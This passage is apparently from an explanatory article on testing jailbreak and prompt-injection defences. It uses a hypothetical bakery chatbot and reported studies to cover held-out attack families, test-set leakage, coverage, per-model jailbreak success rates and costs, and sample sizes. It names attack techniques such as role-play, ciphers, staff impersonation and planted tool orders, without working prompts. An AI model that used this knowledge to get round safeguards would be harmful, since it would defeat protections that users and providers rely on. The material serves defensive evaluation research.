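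The paper correctly describes its training and evaluation prompts as "strictly disjoint". The results are fairly strong evidence that the safeguard generalizes to new goals, because a rule tuned on ten requests about one subject helped across 24 categories of harm. But they provide no evidence about new families of attack, because the evaluation used the same 22 attack methods as the training.

### From a pile of attacks to a held-out set

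The tester first lists everything that shaped the mitigation. At the bakery, this includes the attacks the author tried, the articles about jailbreaks they read, the leaks customers reported, and any refusal examples copied into the prompt. If a language model helped write the rule, its training data may contain most public jailbreaks. The tester can't check that, but should record that a model was used.

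Next, the tester groups the attacks into families by mechanism, meaning why each attack is supposed to work, rather than by name or source. Two role-play scripts with different characters belong in the same family. A script that uses both role-play and a cipher needs both labels, and it has to stay out of the development set if either family is held out. It helps if two people label the attacks separately and settle their disagreements before anyone sees a result.

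The next step is to remove near-duplicates. People who share jailbreaks copy and edit each other's work, and researchers often generate attacks from templates. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built 5,441 prompts from templates and found that, after an ordinary random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injection, groups prompts that descend from the same original or whose texts overlap by about 80%, and puts each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. Tracing the originals matters because a prompt and its encoded copy may have no text in common. The evaluation also scores the detector with an ordinary split, and the gap between the two scores shows how much the duplicates raised the ordinary one.

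Goals need the same check. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, reports that the prompts in one published attack collection all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end, so even hundreds of them test only one goal. The study replaced them with 850 different requests.

The tester then splits the attacks by family, before anyone tunes the mitigation. Choosing the held-out families at random is safest, because the choice can decide the result. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards against two families of attack. One used a genetic search that repeatedly altered the most successful attacks, and the other used a search driven by a language model. A prompt that primes the model to refuse failed 75% of the time against the genetic search and 7% against the language model. Much of that gap must come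 from the number of attempts, since the genetic search tried a median of 720 candidates per goal and the language model 24. But a guard model in the same study failed more often against the language model (19%) than against the genetic search (3%). A developer who tested with only one family could pick the wrong safeguard.

Once tuning ends, the developer freezes the mitigation by saving its exact text, its position in the request, the model version and settings, the judge, and the rule for borderline replies. If the provider updates the model before the test, the developer is no longer testing the system it froze and should say so.

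Someone who didn't write the mitigation then opens the held-out set and runs it once, making as many attempts with each attack as the plan calls for. The bakery reports the results, whatever they are. If it reads the failures and adds a sentence to the rule, those attacks become part of the development set, and the new rule needs a fresh held-out set. It therefore helps to collect more attacks than one test requires and keep some unseen for later tests.

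### A worked split

Suppose the bakery has 6 families of 10 variants each and 40 attacker goals. Every variant can go with every goal, so there are 6 × 10 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The tester holds out 2 whole families, 3 variants from each of the other 4 families, and 10 goals.

| Attacks | Goals | Pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 variants in each of 4 families | 30 | 840 | Development |
| The other 3 variants in each of those families | 30 | 360 | Testing new variants |
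| All 10 variants in each of 2 held-out families | 30 | 600 | Testing new families |
| All 60 variants | 10 held-out goals | 600 | Testing new goals |

The rule's author may use only the 840 development pairs, about a third of the total. This leaves the author with much less to work from, but each of the other groups tests something different. If the rule blocks nearly everything in the development group and the new-variant group but fails on the new families, it probably depends on features of the families its author knew. If it fails mainly on the new goals, it may be too specific about which recipes are secret.

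Of the 600 pairs with new goals, 280 use one of the 28 development variants, so only the goal is new. Another 120 combine a new goal with a new variant, and 200 combine a new goal with a new attack family. The tester should report these three groups separately. The 280 pairs give the cleanest test of new goals, while the 200 are the hardest test in the collection and the closest to a truly unexpected attack.

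The pair counts make the test look larger than it is. The 600 pairs in the new-family group come from 20 variants and two mechanisms, so they provide little evidence about a third mechanism. The new-variant group contains only 12 variants. Adding goals would increase the number of pairs, but not the number of variants or mechanisms.

This split also doesn't test combinations of techniques, other languages or long conversations. The bakery could translate some of the held-out variants, put others at the end of long chats, and combine a few techniques from different development families. It is best to report each of these groups separately too, since a single average would depend mostly on how many of each the tester happened to make.

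### Leave-one-family-out testing

With only two held-out families, the result depends heavily on which two are drawn. Leave-one-family-out testing withholds each family in turn. The tester withholds role-play, tunes the mitigation on the other five families, and tests it on role-play. The tester then starts again with encoding withheld, and so on through all six. The average result shows how well the tuning method works on a family it has no examples of. The worst result matters as much, because an attacker can choose the weakest point.

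The procedure produces six mitigations, each built from five of the six attack families. The bakery's final mitigation would normally draw on all six, so the procedure tests the method of making mitigations rather than the one the bakery will use. This works well when the method is a program that searches for the best phrasing, because the tester can restart the program from scratch each time. It works poorly for handwritten rules because an author who has read role-play attacks cannot forget them, so the bakery would need six authors, each of whom had seen a different five families.

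Withholding whole types of attack from training can make a test much harder, as Akhi's experiment with a prompt-injection classifier shows. The classifier scored 100% on a random split. When Akhi withheld three types of attack (disguised text, instructions split into pieces, and other languages), accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for labeling every prompt an attack. Akhi then added 24 examples of disguised and split attacks to the training data, and accuracy on a subset of the test rose from 66.7% to 96.5%, so a few leaked examples can make a hard test easy. The test included only eight attacks in other languages, too few to show much about how the classifier handles them. The size of the effect also may not carry over to safety prompts.

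Akhi also ran a published classifier from the security company ProtectAI on the same test. It scored 93.6% and caught all 300 disguised attacks, of which Akhi's own classifier caught only 18.2%. According to Akhi, this is probably because ProtectAI's training data covered more types of attack. If so, the disguised attacks were unseen only for Akhi's classifier. Evaluators who use a ready-made "unseen" test set therefore need to check it against how each mitigation was developed.

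Near-perfect results are a reason to look more closely at the attack families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a leave-one-family-out test of AdvGuard, a separate filter that detects attempts to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt. The filter was trained on three families of attacks and tested on a fourth. On average, it caught 99.98% of attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms.

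The four families are all published attack tools or methods, but they produce their queries differently. For example, one paraphrases and another trains a language model to attack. All four have the same aim, though, and they are likely to share the pattern AdvGuard detects, which is a series of similar questions that keep returning to the same secret. A new attack tool may therefore still produce a pattern the filter can detect. When Nayan and colleagues mixed the attacks into ordinary traffic in their main experiment, the filter caught between 91% and 100% of them, so the leave-one-out test was probably also easier in other ways. The leave-one-out result is good evidence that AdvGuard will catch another tool of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who asks a few questions that look unrelated, and all the prompts were in English.

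The underlying weakness of leave-one-family-out testing is that what counts as new depends on the family labels, and researchers don't agree on the labels. *Beyond AUROC* counts twelve jailbreak families, but three of them are the same persuasion method run with different text generators, so withholding one would leave the other two in the development set. *TERM* (2026), which tests a defence against seven families, has one family for ciphers and another that mixes role-play, encoding and other mechanisms. Withholding the cipher family would still leave encoding in the development set as part of the mixed family. *DoubtProbe* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into just three broad families, roughly those written by hand, those found by automated search, and those that combine automation with elaborate structure. Withholding one of these would make the test much harder.

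No grouping is correct for every purpose, but a tester can show readers which one they used by publishing the rule for assigning labels and the list of attacks in each family. They can also repeat the test with a coarser grouping. If the mitigation holds when the tester withholds one tool but fails when they withhold every tool that works in a similar way, the finer grouping made the mitigation look more effective against unseen attacks than it was.

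### How attacks leak between the sets

Even a careful split can fail if information about the held-out attacks reaches the people or programs that shape the mitigation. Public benchmarks are the most obvious way this happens. A provider may have trained its model on a well-known attack set, so that it refuses those attacks with or without the bakery's rule. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluated detectors of prompt injection and measured how much their training data overlapped with the tests. A black-box tester can't do this for a commercial model, because the training data is secret. The best protection is to write new attacks and goals and keep them private, as the industry group MLCommons does with its attack set. A private set can still leak if the tester sends it to a provider that trains on customers' messages, so the API's terms are worth reading first.

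Repeated peeking is harder to notice. If the bakery keeps editing its rule and retesting it on the held-out attacks until the score looks good, it may keep a version that was merely lucky, as with the best of the 200 phrasings. The reported score is then too good, even though nobody copied an attack into the rule. A colleague outside the project can hold the attacks and count how often anyone uses them.

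The most direct leak is to choose a mitigation and evaluate it on the same attacks. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) did this in one part of *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They mapped AI systems by how similarly they respond, so that a system could be protected with a mitigation optimised for a close neighbour. Each mitigation was a single refusal example placed before the user's message. In that part, they gave one small model 100 different system prompts and treated each version as a separate system. For each of 21 versions, they tried 100 refusal examples on 99 attacks and kept the best. They then transferred the selected examples to 55 other versions and tested them on the same 99 attacks.

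The transferred examples beat randomly chosen ones on 91% of the versions. But they had some advantage from the start, because they had been selected for doing well on these same attacks and the random examples had not. Since only the system prompts were new, the result supports a claim that the refusal examples carry over to other system prompts, but it can't show that they work on unseen attacks.

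Helm and colleagues were more careful when they compared 82 models. They chose the examples on 99 attacks and tested them on 550. Thirty attacks appeared in both sets, but removing them changed no conclusion. On these mostly new attacks, an example optimised for a randomly chosen model did no better than a random example according to one judge, and slightly better according to another. The two parts of the study differ in other ways, so the leak may not explain the contrast. In a further check on held-out attacks, the optimised examples increased refusals of harmless requests by about as much as they reduced harmful answers.

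Attacks made with the help of the target model can distort the test more subtly, by making the rule look more effective than it is. Many attack programs revise a prompt until it works. If the tester runs such a program on the bakery's chatbot without the rule and keeps only the successes, some of those successes will have been luck and won't recur, with or without the rule. Others will depend on the exact text the model reads, so adding any paragraph, even one about opening hours, might break them.

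Lowet and Kurzeja made a milder selection of this kind, using fixed jailbreaks that had worked on at least 10% of requests to the unprotected model. This is sensible if the aim is to leave room for improvement, but it excludes any attack that fails on the unprotected model and works once a safety prompt is present. To avoid this, the tester can generate attacks on a different model and keep both the failures and the successes. If the attacks have to come from the target, the tester should at least rerun them on the unprotected system and use the new results as the baseline.

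Using the same judge for tuning and testing can also bias the results. Reš and colleagues used one language model both to guide the evolution of their punctuation rule and to score the final test. They point out that separate prompts don't prevent the rule from exploiting that judge's quirks. For example, a rule might produce garbled answers that the judge marks as harmless but a person would still find useful. Scoring the held-out set with a judge not used in tuning would help catch this.

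## How much of the attack space a test covers

The worked split gave the bakery 60 variants in six families. The tester can't say what share of all possible attacks that is, because customers can type anything into a chat box and people keep inventing new attacks, so there is no total to divide by.

A model reads a limited number of tokens, so the set of possible messages is finite, but nearly all possible messages are gibberish. Even a chatbot that gave its secret lemon cake recipe to anyone who said "please" would leak it in response to only a tiny fraction of them. A useful attack success rate has to be measured on attacks from a narrower source, such as a forum, a toolkit or a red team, and it describes only that source.

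Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare an attack success rate (ASR) to a survival rate in a drug trial. The trial's survival rate estimates the rate in a wider group of patients, and it means little unless that group is specified. For an ASR, the tester has to specify what counts as success, which goals attackers have and how common each is, and what methods, resources and information attackers can use. Changing any of these changes what the ASR estimates.

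Chouldechova and colleagues take their examples from well-known jailbreak studies. One study reported success rates above 80% on ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that only one of the ten requests clearly violated the policy, so the high rate was poor evidence of a safety problem. Another study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but it used 392 responses per goal for its own attack and only one for the rival.

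### Families, combinations and likely attackers

A tester can measure how much of a list of attacks a test covers, but not how much of all possible attacks. The simplest list is one of attack families. For example, *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by mechanism, and the bakery could report how many of the seven it tested. That fraction depends on who wrote the list, and a family counts as covered even if the bakery tested only one weak variant of it.

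MLCommons (2026) complains that organisations "evaluate different implicit attack sets", which makes their coverage claims hard to defend. It proposes publishing a taxonomy first and choosing attacks from it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them, averaged over all systems, hazards and attacks tested. MLCommons plans to extend the next version to every category of its taxonomy, which may well change the average even if every model stays the same.

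A tester can cover every family and still miss combinations, as the attack on SAGE showed. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) describes a partial solution from software testing. Suppose the bakery wants to vary the language (three options), the position in the conversation (three options), and whether the attack uses a cipher, a role-play character and a follow-up message. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings at least once. If no failure requires a combination of more than two settings, those nine tests will reveal the same failures as all 72.

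This lets the bakery count what share of the combinations it has tested, but only for the five factors it thought of. The reasoning also assumes that a failure shows up every time the settings that cause it occur together. A chatbot may leak on one try in twenty, so the bakery would have to repeat each test many times. Nine tests can also easily miss a failure that needs a cipher, a character and a follow-up all at once.

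Coverage of likely attacker behaviour is a separate measure, because a tester could run thousands of variants that no customer would send and omit the one that everybody tries first. To find out what people do, Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack a small Italian model. One task was to make it reveal a hidden word that its system prompt protected, which is similar to the bakery's problem. The students produced 1,364 conversations with about three attack messages in each, and role-play was among their favourite techniques.

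Experts seem to favor different attacks. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen of the 28 used ciphers. This collection isn't strictly comparable with the students', because it is a selection of attacks and theirs includes everything they tried. Still, a test set full of role-play would represent the students' attacks fairly well but those experts' attacks badly.

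The bakery's own chat logs would help estimate everyday leaks to ordinary customers. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, many of those who jailbreak said they did it to explore boundaries, for entertainment, or to get information the chatbot had refused. Logs of such people contain little about what a determined rival baker would do.

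### FAR.AI's attack space

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) took a more systematic approach. It defined a large space of attacks and sampled it in two ways, so it illustrates well how much the sampling matters.

They started with 67 techniques, most of which they adapted from research papers, code repositories and online communities. They avoided copying public jailbreaks word for word, since companies tend to patch those. The techniques fall into four groups:

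- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example inside a document with gaps to fill in
- 21 augmentations, which strengthen the attack, such as a persona or an appeal to authority
- 17 transformations, which change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply

A variant has one core strategy, any set of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. If every combination were possible, there would be 23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7, or about 6 billion, variants. Many combinations don't make sense, and Timm and colleagues put the number of valid ones at over 100 million. That number is a poor denominator for measuring coverage because it depends on how they divided up the techniques. Adding one augmentation compatible with all the other techniques would double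 it, even if the augmentation had no effect on any model.

They drew 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer composed another 500 by hand. Both pools were spread evenly across the 23 core strategies, so the red-teamer couldn't use the best strategy 500 times but could choose what to combine with each one.

Timm and colleagues used 360 attacker goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half were technical requests that two outside experts had both reviewed, and half were more general requests with an obviously harmful purpose. Running 1,500 variants on every goal and four models would have taken over 2 million conversations, so they used a three-stage screen instead and made a separate decision for each combination of variant, model and domain.

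| Stage | Goals in the domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | At least 4 |
| 2 | 24 different ones | At least 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | At least 54 |

A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it passed the third stage, which meant it worked on at least 75% of the domain's goals. The first stage took 240,000 conversations and eliminated most of the candidates with little testing of each. It probably eliminated few good ones, since a variant that works on 75% of goals has about a 3% chance of failing on five or more of eight goals.

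The judge was a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which scored each response on three things: how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the goal, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. A response had to pass on all three to count as a jailbreak. To check the judge, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses. Reviewers then rechecked the 84 cases where the judge and the human labeller disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. After this review, the judge was found to have wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. These error rates may be a little low, because rechecking only the disagreements could make the judge look better but not worse.

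Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, because a search against a live model is expensive to repeat across so many variants and goals. This omission matters most for the strongest models, since the team expects adaptive attacks to be particularly effective where static ones stop working. They also didn't test the models as agents with tools or check whether the harmful answers were accurate. FAR.AI also deliberately held back some attacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

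### The same model at 6.3% and 77%

The table counts a variant once if it was a universal jailbreak in at least one domain.

| Model | Random variants (of 1,000) | Expert variants (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4.5 has a failure rate of 77% when a red-teamer picks the attack variants and 6.3% when they are picked at random. The model, goals, judge and list of techniques were the same. The core strategies were also equally common in both pools, so the difference comes from the techniques combined with them. The red-teamer kept reusing a few that tend to work, while the random pool included many that had no effect or weakened the attack.

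The red-teamer seems to have exploited the same kinds of weakness as the random variants. In domains where random variants did well against Grok or Gemini, expert variants usually did well too, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten model-domain pairs. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise makes attacks more effective against weak points that random search already finds. If that holds elsewhere, random testing may locate a safeguard's weak points fairly well but measure their severity poorly.

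The random rate supports statistical claims about the toolkit, but no attacker chooses at random from 67 techniques. The expert rate is closer to what a skilled person could do, but it depends on one person's choices, and another red-teamer might have scored 50% or 90%. The combined rate for all 1,500 variants is about 30%, which mostly reflects the relative sizes of the two pools.

The bakery should therefore test its rule on both a random sample and a set chosen by someone experienced, and report the two results separately. When it compares two versions of the rule, it also has to test both on the same pools. If it tests version A on random variants and version B on ones a red-teamer picked, A will look better even if the two versions are identical.

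These results come from finished services, so they don't show what any safety prompt contributed. Claude Fable 5's API rejected all the plain requests before the model generated anything, which suggests a separate filter provided much of the protection.

### What none in 1,000 allows

If a test of 1,000 random variants finds no universal jailbreaks, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence (three divided by the number of variants tested). In a space of 100 million variants, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore each have up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks made from these 67 techniques, and an attacker needs only one. By the same arithmetic, Grok 4.5 would have about 6 million.

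The limit is valid only if the draws were random and the screen and judge missed nothing. The draws were random within each core strategy, but each strategy got an equal share of the pool however many valid combinations it had. The 0.3% is therefore a share of what the sampling procedure produces. It equals a share of the 100 million only if all the strategies have about the same number of combinations.

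An overall limit can also hide a weakness to one strategy or combination. With 1,000 variants spread over 23 strategies, each strategy got about 43. Finding none in 43 allows a true share of up to about 7% for that strategy, which is higher than Grok's overall rate. If the random pool used each transformation, including "none", about equally often, a given pairing of strategy and transformation would have come up two or three times. Most combinations of strategy, transformation and follow-up would never have come up.

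The judge is a more serious concern than the screen because it misses some real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, a variant that worked on 75% of the goals would score only about 58% and fail the last stage. The misses may not be spread evenly, and hundreds of variants did pass on Grok, but the limit applies to variants that score 75% with this judge, not to variants that work on 75% of the goals. The size of the problem is unknown for the two clean models. The validation sample included 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models, but none counted as a real jailbreak after the review, so they can't be used to measure how often the judge misses one.

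The expert pool provides evidence beyond the 0.3%. None of its 500 variants worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although 385 of them worked on Grok. One person's choices aren't a random sample, so this result doesn't give an upper limit for the whole space. But it is good evidence that the combinations an experienced attacker would try first don't work on those two models, which for most purposes is more reassuring than 1,000 random failures.

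### The price of finding one

Timm and colleagues also express robustness in dollars, as the expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak. They imagine an attacker who takes variants from the random pool one at a time, tries each on eight goals, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on many more goals to make sure it is reliable. The attacker stops at the first variant that passes. The cost is the product of four terms:

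cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants per success × redundancy factor

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | The average API charge for trying a variant on one goal | $0.05 |
| Attempts per variant | 8 for the first check, plus 95 more if the variant passes it | 17.5, if one variant in ten passes |
| Variants per success | The size of the pool divided by the number of variants expected to pass both checks | 50 |
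| Redundancy factor | An adjustment for successful variants that resemble each other | 2 |

With these invented values, the cost is 0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50. The full check takes 103 attempts so that it has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a variant that works 75% of the time and an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time.

The redundancy factor is a discount for near-duplicates. For any two variants, Timm and colleagues divide the number of techniques they share by the number of different techniques they use between them, ignoring techniques that every variant in the pool uses. Two variants with three techniques each, two of them in common, have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. If *n* equally successful variants all overlap by the same amount *r*, their effective number is

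*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

Suppose ten of the bakery's variants get the recipe. They count as ten if they have nothing in common and as one if they are identical. With an overlap of 0.5, they count as about 1.8, so the redundancy factor is 10 ÷ 1.8, or about 5.5, and the estimated cost is about 5.5 times as high as it would be without the discount.

This adjustment may not be a good measure of an attacker's effort. Someone who draws at random from a pool where one variant in 100 works needs 100 draws on average to find one, whether or not the working variants resemble each other. The adjustment makes more sense as a measure of how many separate problems a developer has, since one added sentence might stop ten near-copies but not ten unrelated attacks. Shared techniques are also only a rough sign of a shared cause, because two variants with no technique in common may exploit the same gap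 in the bakery's rule.

The effective number is useful for much more than dollar estimates. If the bakery generates 1,000 variants by rewording 20 scripts, the result mostly reflects those 20 scripts, and the tester should treat the sample size as closer to 20 than to 1,000.

By this measure, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found none for either model. FAR.AI's headline figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini use a simpler measure, the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found.

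If there are no successes, the third term would require dividing by zero, so Timm and colleagues assume about three successes in the pool, the most that is compatible with seeing none at 95% confidence. This gives a floor of about $14,200, which they report for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain and for the other two models in biology. The formula gives an average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less by succeeding on the first try, and an attacker who knows which techniques work wouldn't search at random. The paper's description of the floor as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists is therefore too strong.

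The $14,200 figure is also suspicious because it is the same for all four models, although the formula includes each model's own price. It is the same even for an attacker who skips the first check and gives every variant the full 103 attempts, which ought to cost far more. It is best read as a shared marker for "nothing found".

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Skipping the first check raised the cost of jailbreaking Grok to between $719 and $954, but Grok remained the cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini the second cheapest in every setting Timm and colleagues tried. All the figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they exclude the cost of building those tools.

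### Kinds of leak that nobody has seen yet

When a test finds failures, the tester can get some idea of what it has missed from how often each kind of failure recurs. If nearly every failure is of a kind already seen many times, there is probably little left to find with that method, but if most kinds have appeared only once, there are probably many more kinds to find.

The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise. Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it. The chance that the next draw shows a new kind is approximately

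number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of draws.

In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied this to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to try to make it crash. He treats each kind of behaviour as a species and the fuzzer as an ecologist collecting samples. Nearly all the available information about undiscovered species comes from the rare ones already found.

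Suppose the bakery draws 200 variants at random from a toolkit and tries each once on a randomly chosen secret. The chatbot leaks a secret 30 times, and the tester sorts the leaks by what went wrong.

| Kind of leak | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Recipe inside a story | 12 |
| Recipe in cipher | 8 |
| Chatbot believes the customer is staff | 4 |
| Recipe as a correction of a wrong one | 2 |
| Four other kinds | 1 each |

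Four kinds of leak appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next variant reveals a new kind is about 4 ÷ 200, or 2%. The bakery could expect to run about 50 more variants before seeing one. The 200 includes refusals because each of those variants could also have revealed a new kind of leak. To estimate the chance that the next *leak* is of a new kind, the tester would divide by the 30 leaks instead, which gives about 13%.

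Many kinds can remain unseen even when the chance of finding a new one on each draw is low. Böhme also uses an estimate called Chao1, which says that at least about *a*² ÷ (2*b*) kinds remain unseen, where *a* is the number of kinds seen once and *b* the number seen twice. With four kinds seen once and one seen twice, that is 16 ÷ 2 = 8, as many kinds as the bakery has found so far. The estimate is unreliable with so few leaks. If one of the four single leaks had happened twice, the result would have been 9 ÷ 4, or about two.

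Small samples make the Good-Turing estimate uncertain too. According to an appendix to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the error for any mix of kinds is, with 95% confidence, at most 36 percentage points with 200 draws and 16 points with 1,000. To guarantee an error of less than one point with the same confidence, the bakery would need more than 250,000 draws. Actual errors are usually much smaller than these limits, but the bakery's 2% is a rough estimate at best.

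The estimate also depends on how finely the tester labels the leaks. If the tester splits "recipe inside a story" into bedtime stories, film scripts and fan fiction, some of those will have occurred only once, and the estimate will go up. It is best to fix the labelling rule before looking at the leaks.

The estimate also assumes the sampling method stays the same throughout. Fuzzers often break this assumption by building on inputs that worked. In one of Böhme's examples, a fuzzer had exercised 70.5% of a program's statements after ten minutes, and a related forecasting method predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes. The true figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had found a way into a new part of the program. An adaptive attacker who discovers a promising approach can make similarly sudden progress.

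Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the generator that produced the draws. Böhme compares this to a fishing net, which can't catch anything smaller than its mesh. If the bakery's toolkit writes only in English, no number of draws will reveal a leak in Portuguese, and the Good-Turing estimate will approach zero while that leak remains. FAR.AI's random pool has the same limitation, since its rules never produce attacks that use two transformations at once.

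The estimate doesn't help when there are no leaks. It is based on the number of kinds of leak seen exactly once, so it is zero whether after ten draws or 1,000. The limit of three divided by the number of draws is more useful in that case. In fuzzing, Böhme avoids this problem by counting the paths that inputs take through a program, whether or not they crash it. If new paths have become rare, new crashes must be at least as rare. A black-box tester can't see such paths inside a chatbot.

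The bakery could also apply the formula to its customers instead of a toolkit. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out that applying it to reports from a trial release gives the chance that the next user will find something new, rather than the chance that a fuzzer will. They call the result an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 draws, the estimate averaged 8.1% against a true chance of 7.7%, and it was at least as high as the true chance in only 57% of samples.

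A month of the bakery's chat logs would give a rough estimate of how often ordinary customers will cause a new kind of leak. This works for accidental defects because one user running into a defect doesn't make the next user more likely to. But jailbreaks spread, so once a customer has posted a rare one online, last month's logs are a poor guide to how common it is.

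## How many variants, goals and attempts are needed

A tester can work backwards from the limit of three divided by the number of draws to plan the size of a test. The limit assumes that every trial is independent of the others. This is rarely true in tests of chatbots, so a test planned this way can be many times too small.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose every attempt on the bakery's chatbot has the same chance *p* of getting a recipe. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rules out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the one where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

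*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so with more than about 30 attempts the answer is roughly 3/*n*.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest ASR still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

The 0.3% limit for FAR.AI's 1,000 random variants comes from the third row. Some researchers calculate a stricter limit by splitting the 5% between the two ends of an interval. Zhang and colleagues, for example, give an upper limit of 3.6% for an attack that worked on none of 100 goals.

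To plan a test, the bakery can start from the claim it wants to make and use the table to find how many attempts it needs. Supporting "fewer than 1% of attempts succeed" takes about 300 attempts without a leak. A chatbot that leaks on 0.5% of attempts meets that claim, but it would still leak at least once in 300 attempts 78% of the time, and so fail the test. A larger test can allow some leaks. With 3,000 attempts, the bakery could see up to 20 leaks and still claim a rate below 1%, and the same chatbot would pass about nine times in ten.

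### When some attempts succeed

Once some attacks succeed, the tester needs a range around the observed success rate. The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly when the rate is near zero. For an invented result of one leak in 50 attempts, it gives a range from about −2% to 6%, and for no leaks it gives a range of zero width.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising, and its ends are

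(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *r* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. One leak in 50 gives a range from 0.4% to 10.5%. The eight leaks in 50 from the bakery's first invented test, an ASR of 16%, give a range from 8% to 29%.

A study of prompt injection shows how wide these intervals are in small tests. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, to summarise text containing a planted order to use a software tool. They tested six types of order, with and without a safety instruction in the prompt, and ran 24 trials of each combination. With the most effective type, the model followed the order in 12 of 24 trials (50.0%) without the safety instruction and 11 of 24 (45.8%) with it.

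That is 12 trials against 11, a difference of one reply. The Wilson intervals run from 31% to 69% and from 28% to 65%. The instruction could have cut obedience by a third or increased it, and these results are consistent with either. Pooling all six types didn't help much, with 20 successes in 144 trials against 18 in 144. Aljumaily and colleagues rightly describe the effect as not detectable.

A tester would need about 2,250 independent trials with the instruction and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 50% and 45.8%. Comparing the two conditions on the same attacks can reduce this number. Large effects need far fewer trials. In a second experiment with 156 attack trials per condition, a safety instruction lowered obedience from 86% to 55% on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, and the intervals were far from overlapping. On the 1.5B model the rates were 67%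 and 65%, so it was again unclear whether the instruction had an effect.

A 95% confidence interval narrows with the square root of the number of trials. At an observed rate of 50%, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 trials and 5 points with 400.

### Trials that share a variant

Suppose the bakery's tester tries each of 20 variants on 50 attacker goals, and the chatbot refuses all 1,000 attempts. The table above would give a limit of 0.3%. But if the chatbot recognises a particular role-play script as a trick, it will probably refuse that script whether the customer wants the lemon cake or the sourdough. After the first few refusals, testing the script on more goals adds little information about it.

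Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, written *ρ*. It is 0 if the result of one trial with a variant says nothing about the next trial with the same variant. It is 1 if every variant works either on all goals or on none. The design effect then gives the factor by which the overlap shrinks the sample:

design effect = 1 + (trials per variant − 1) × *ρ*.

With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 1,000 trials carry about as much information as 64 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 15.7), and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 4.6%.

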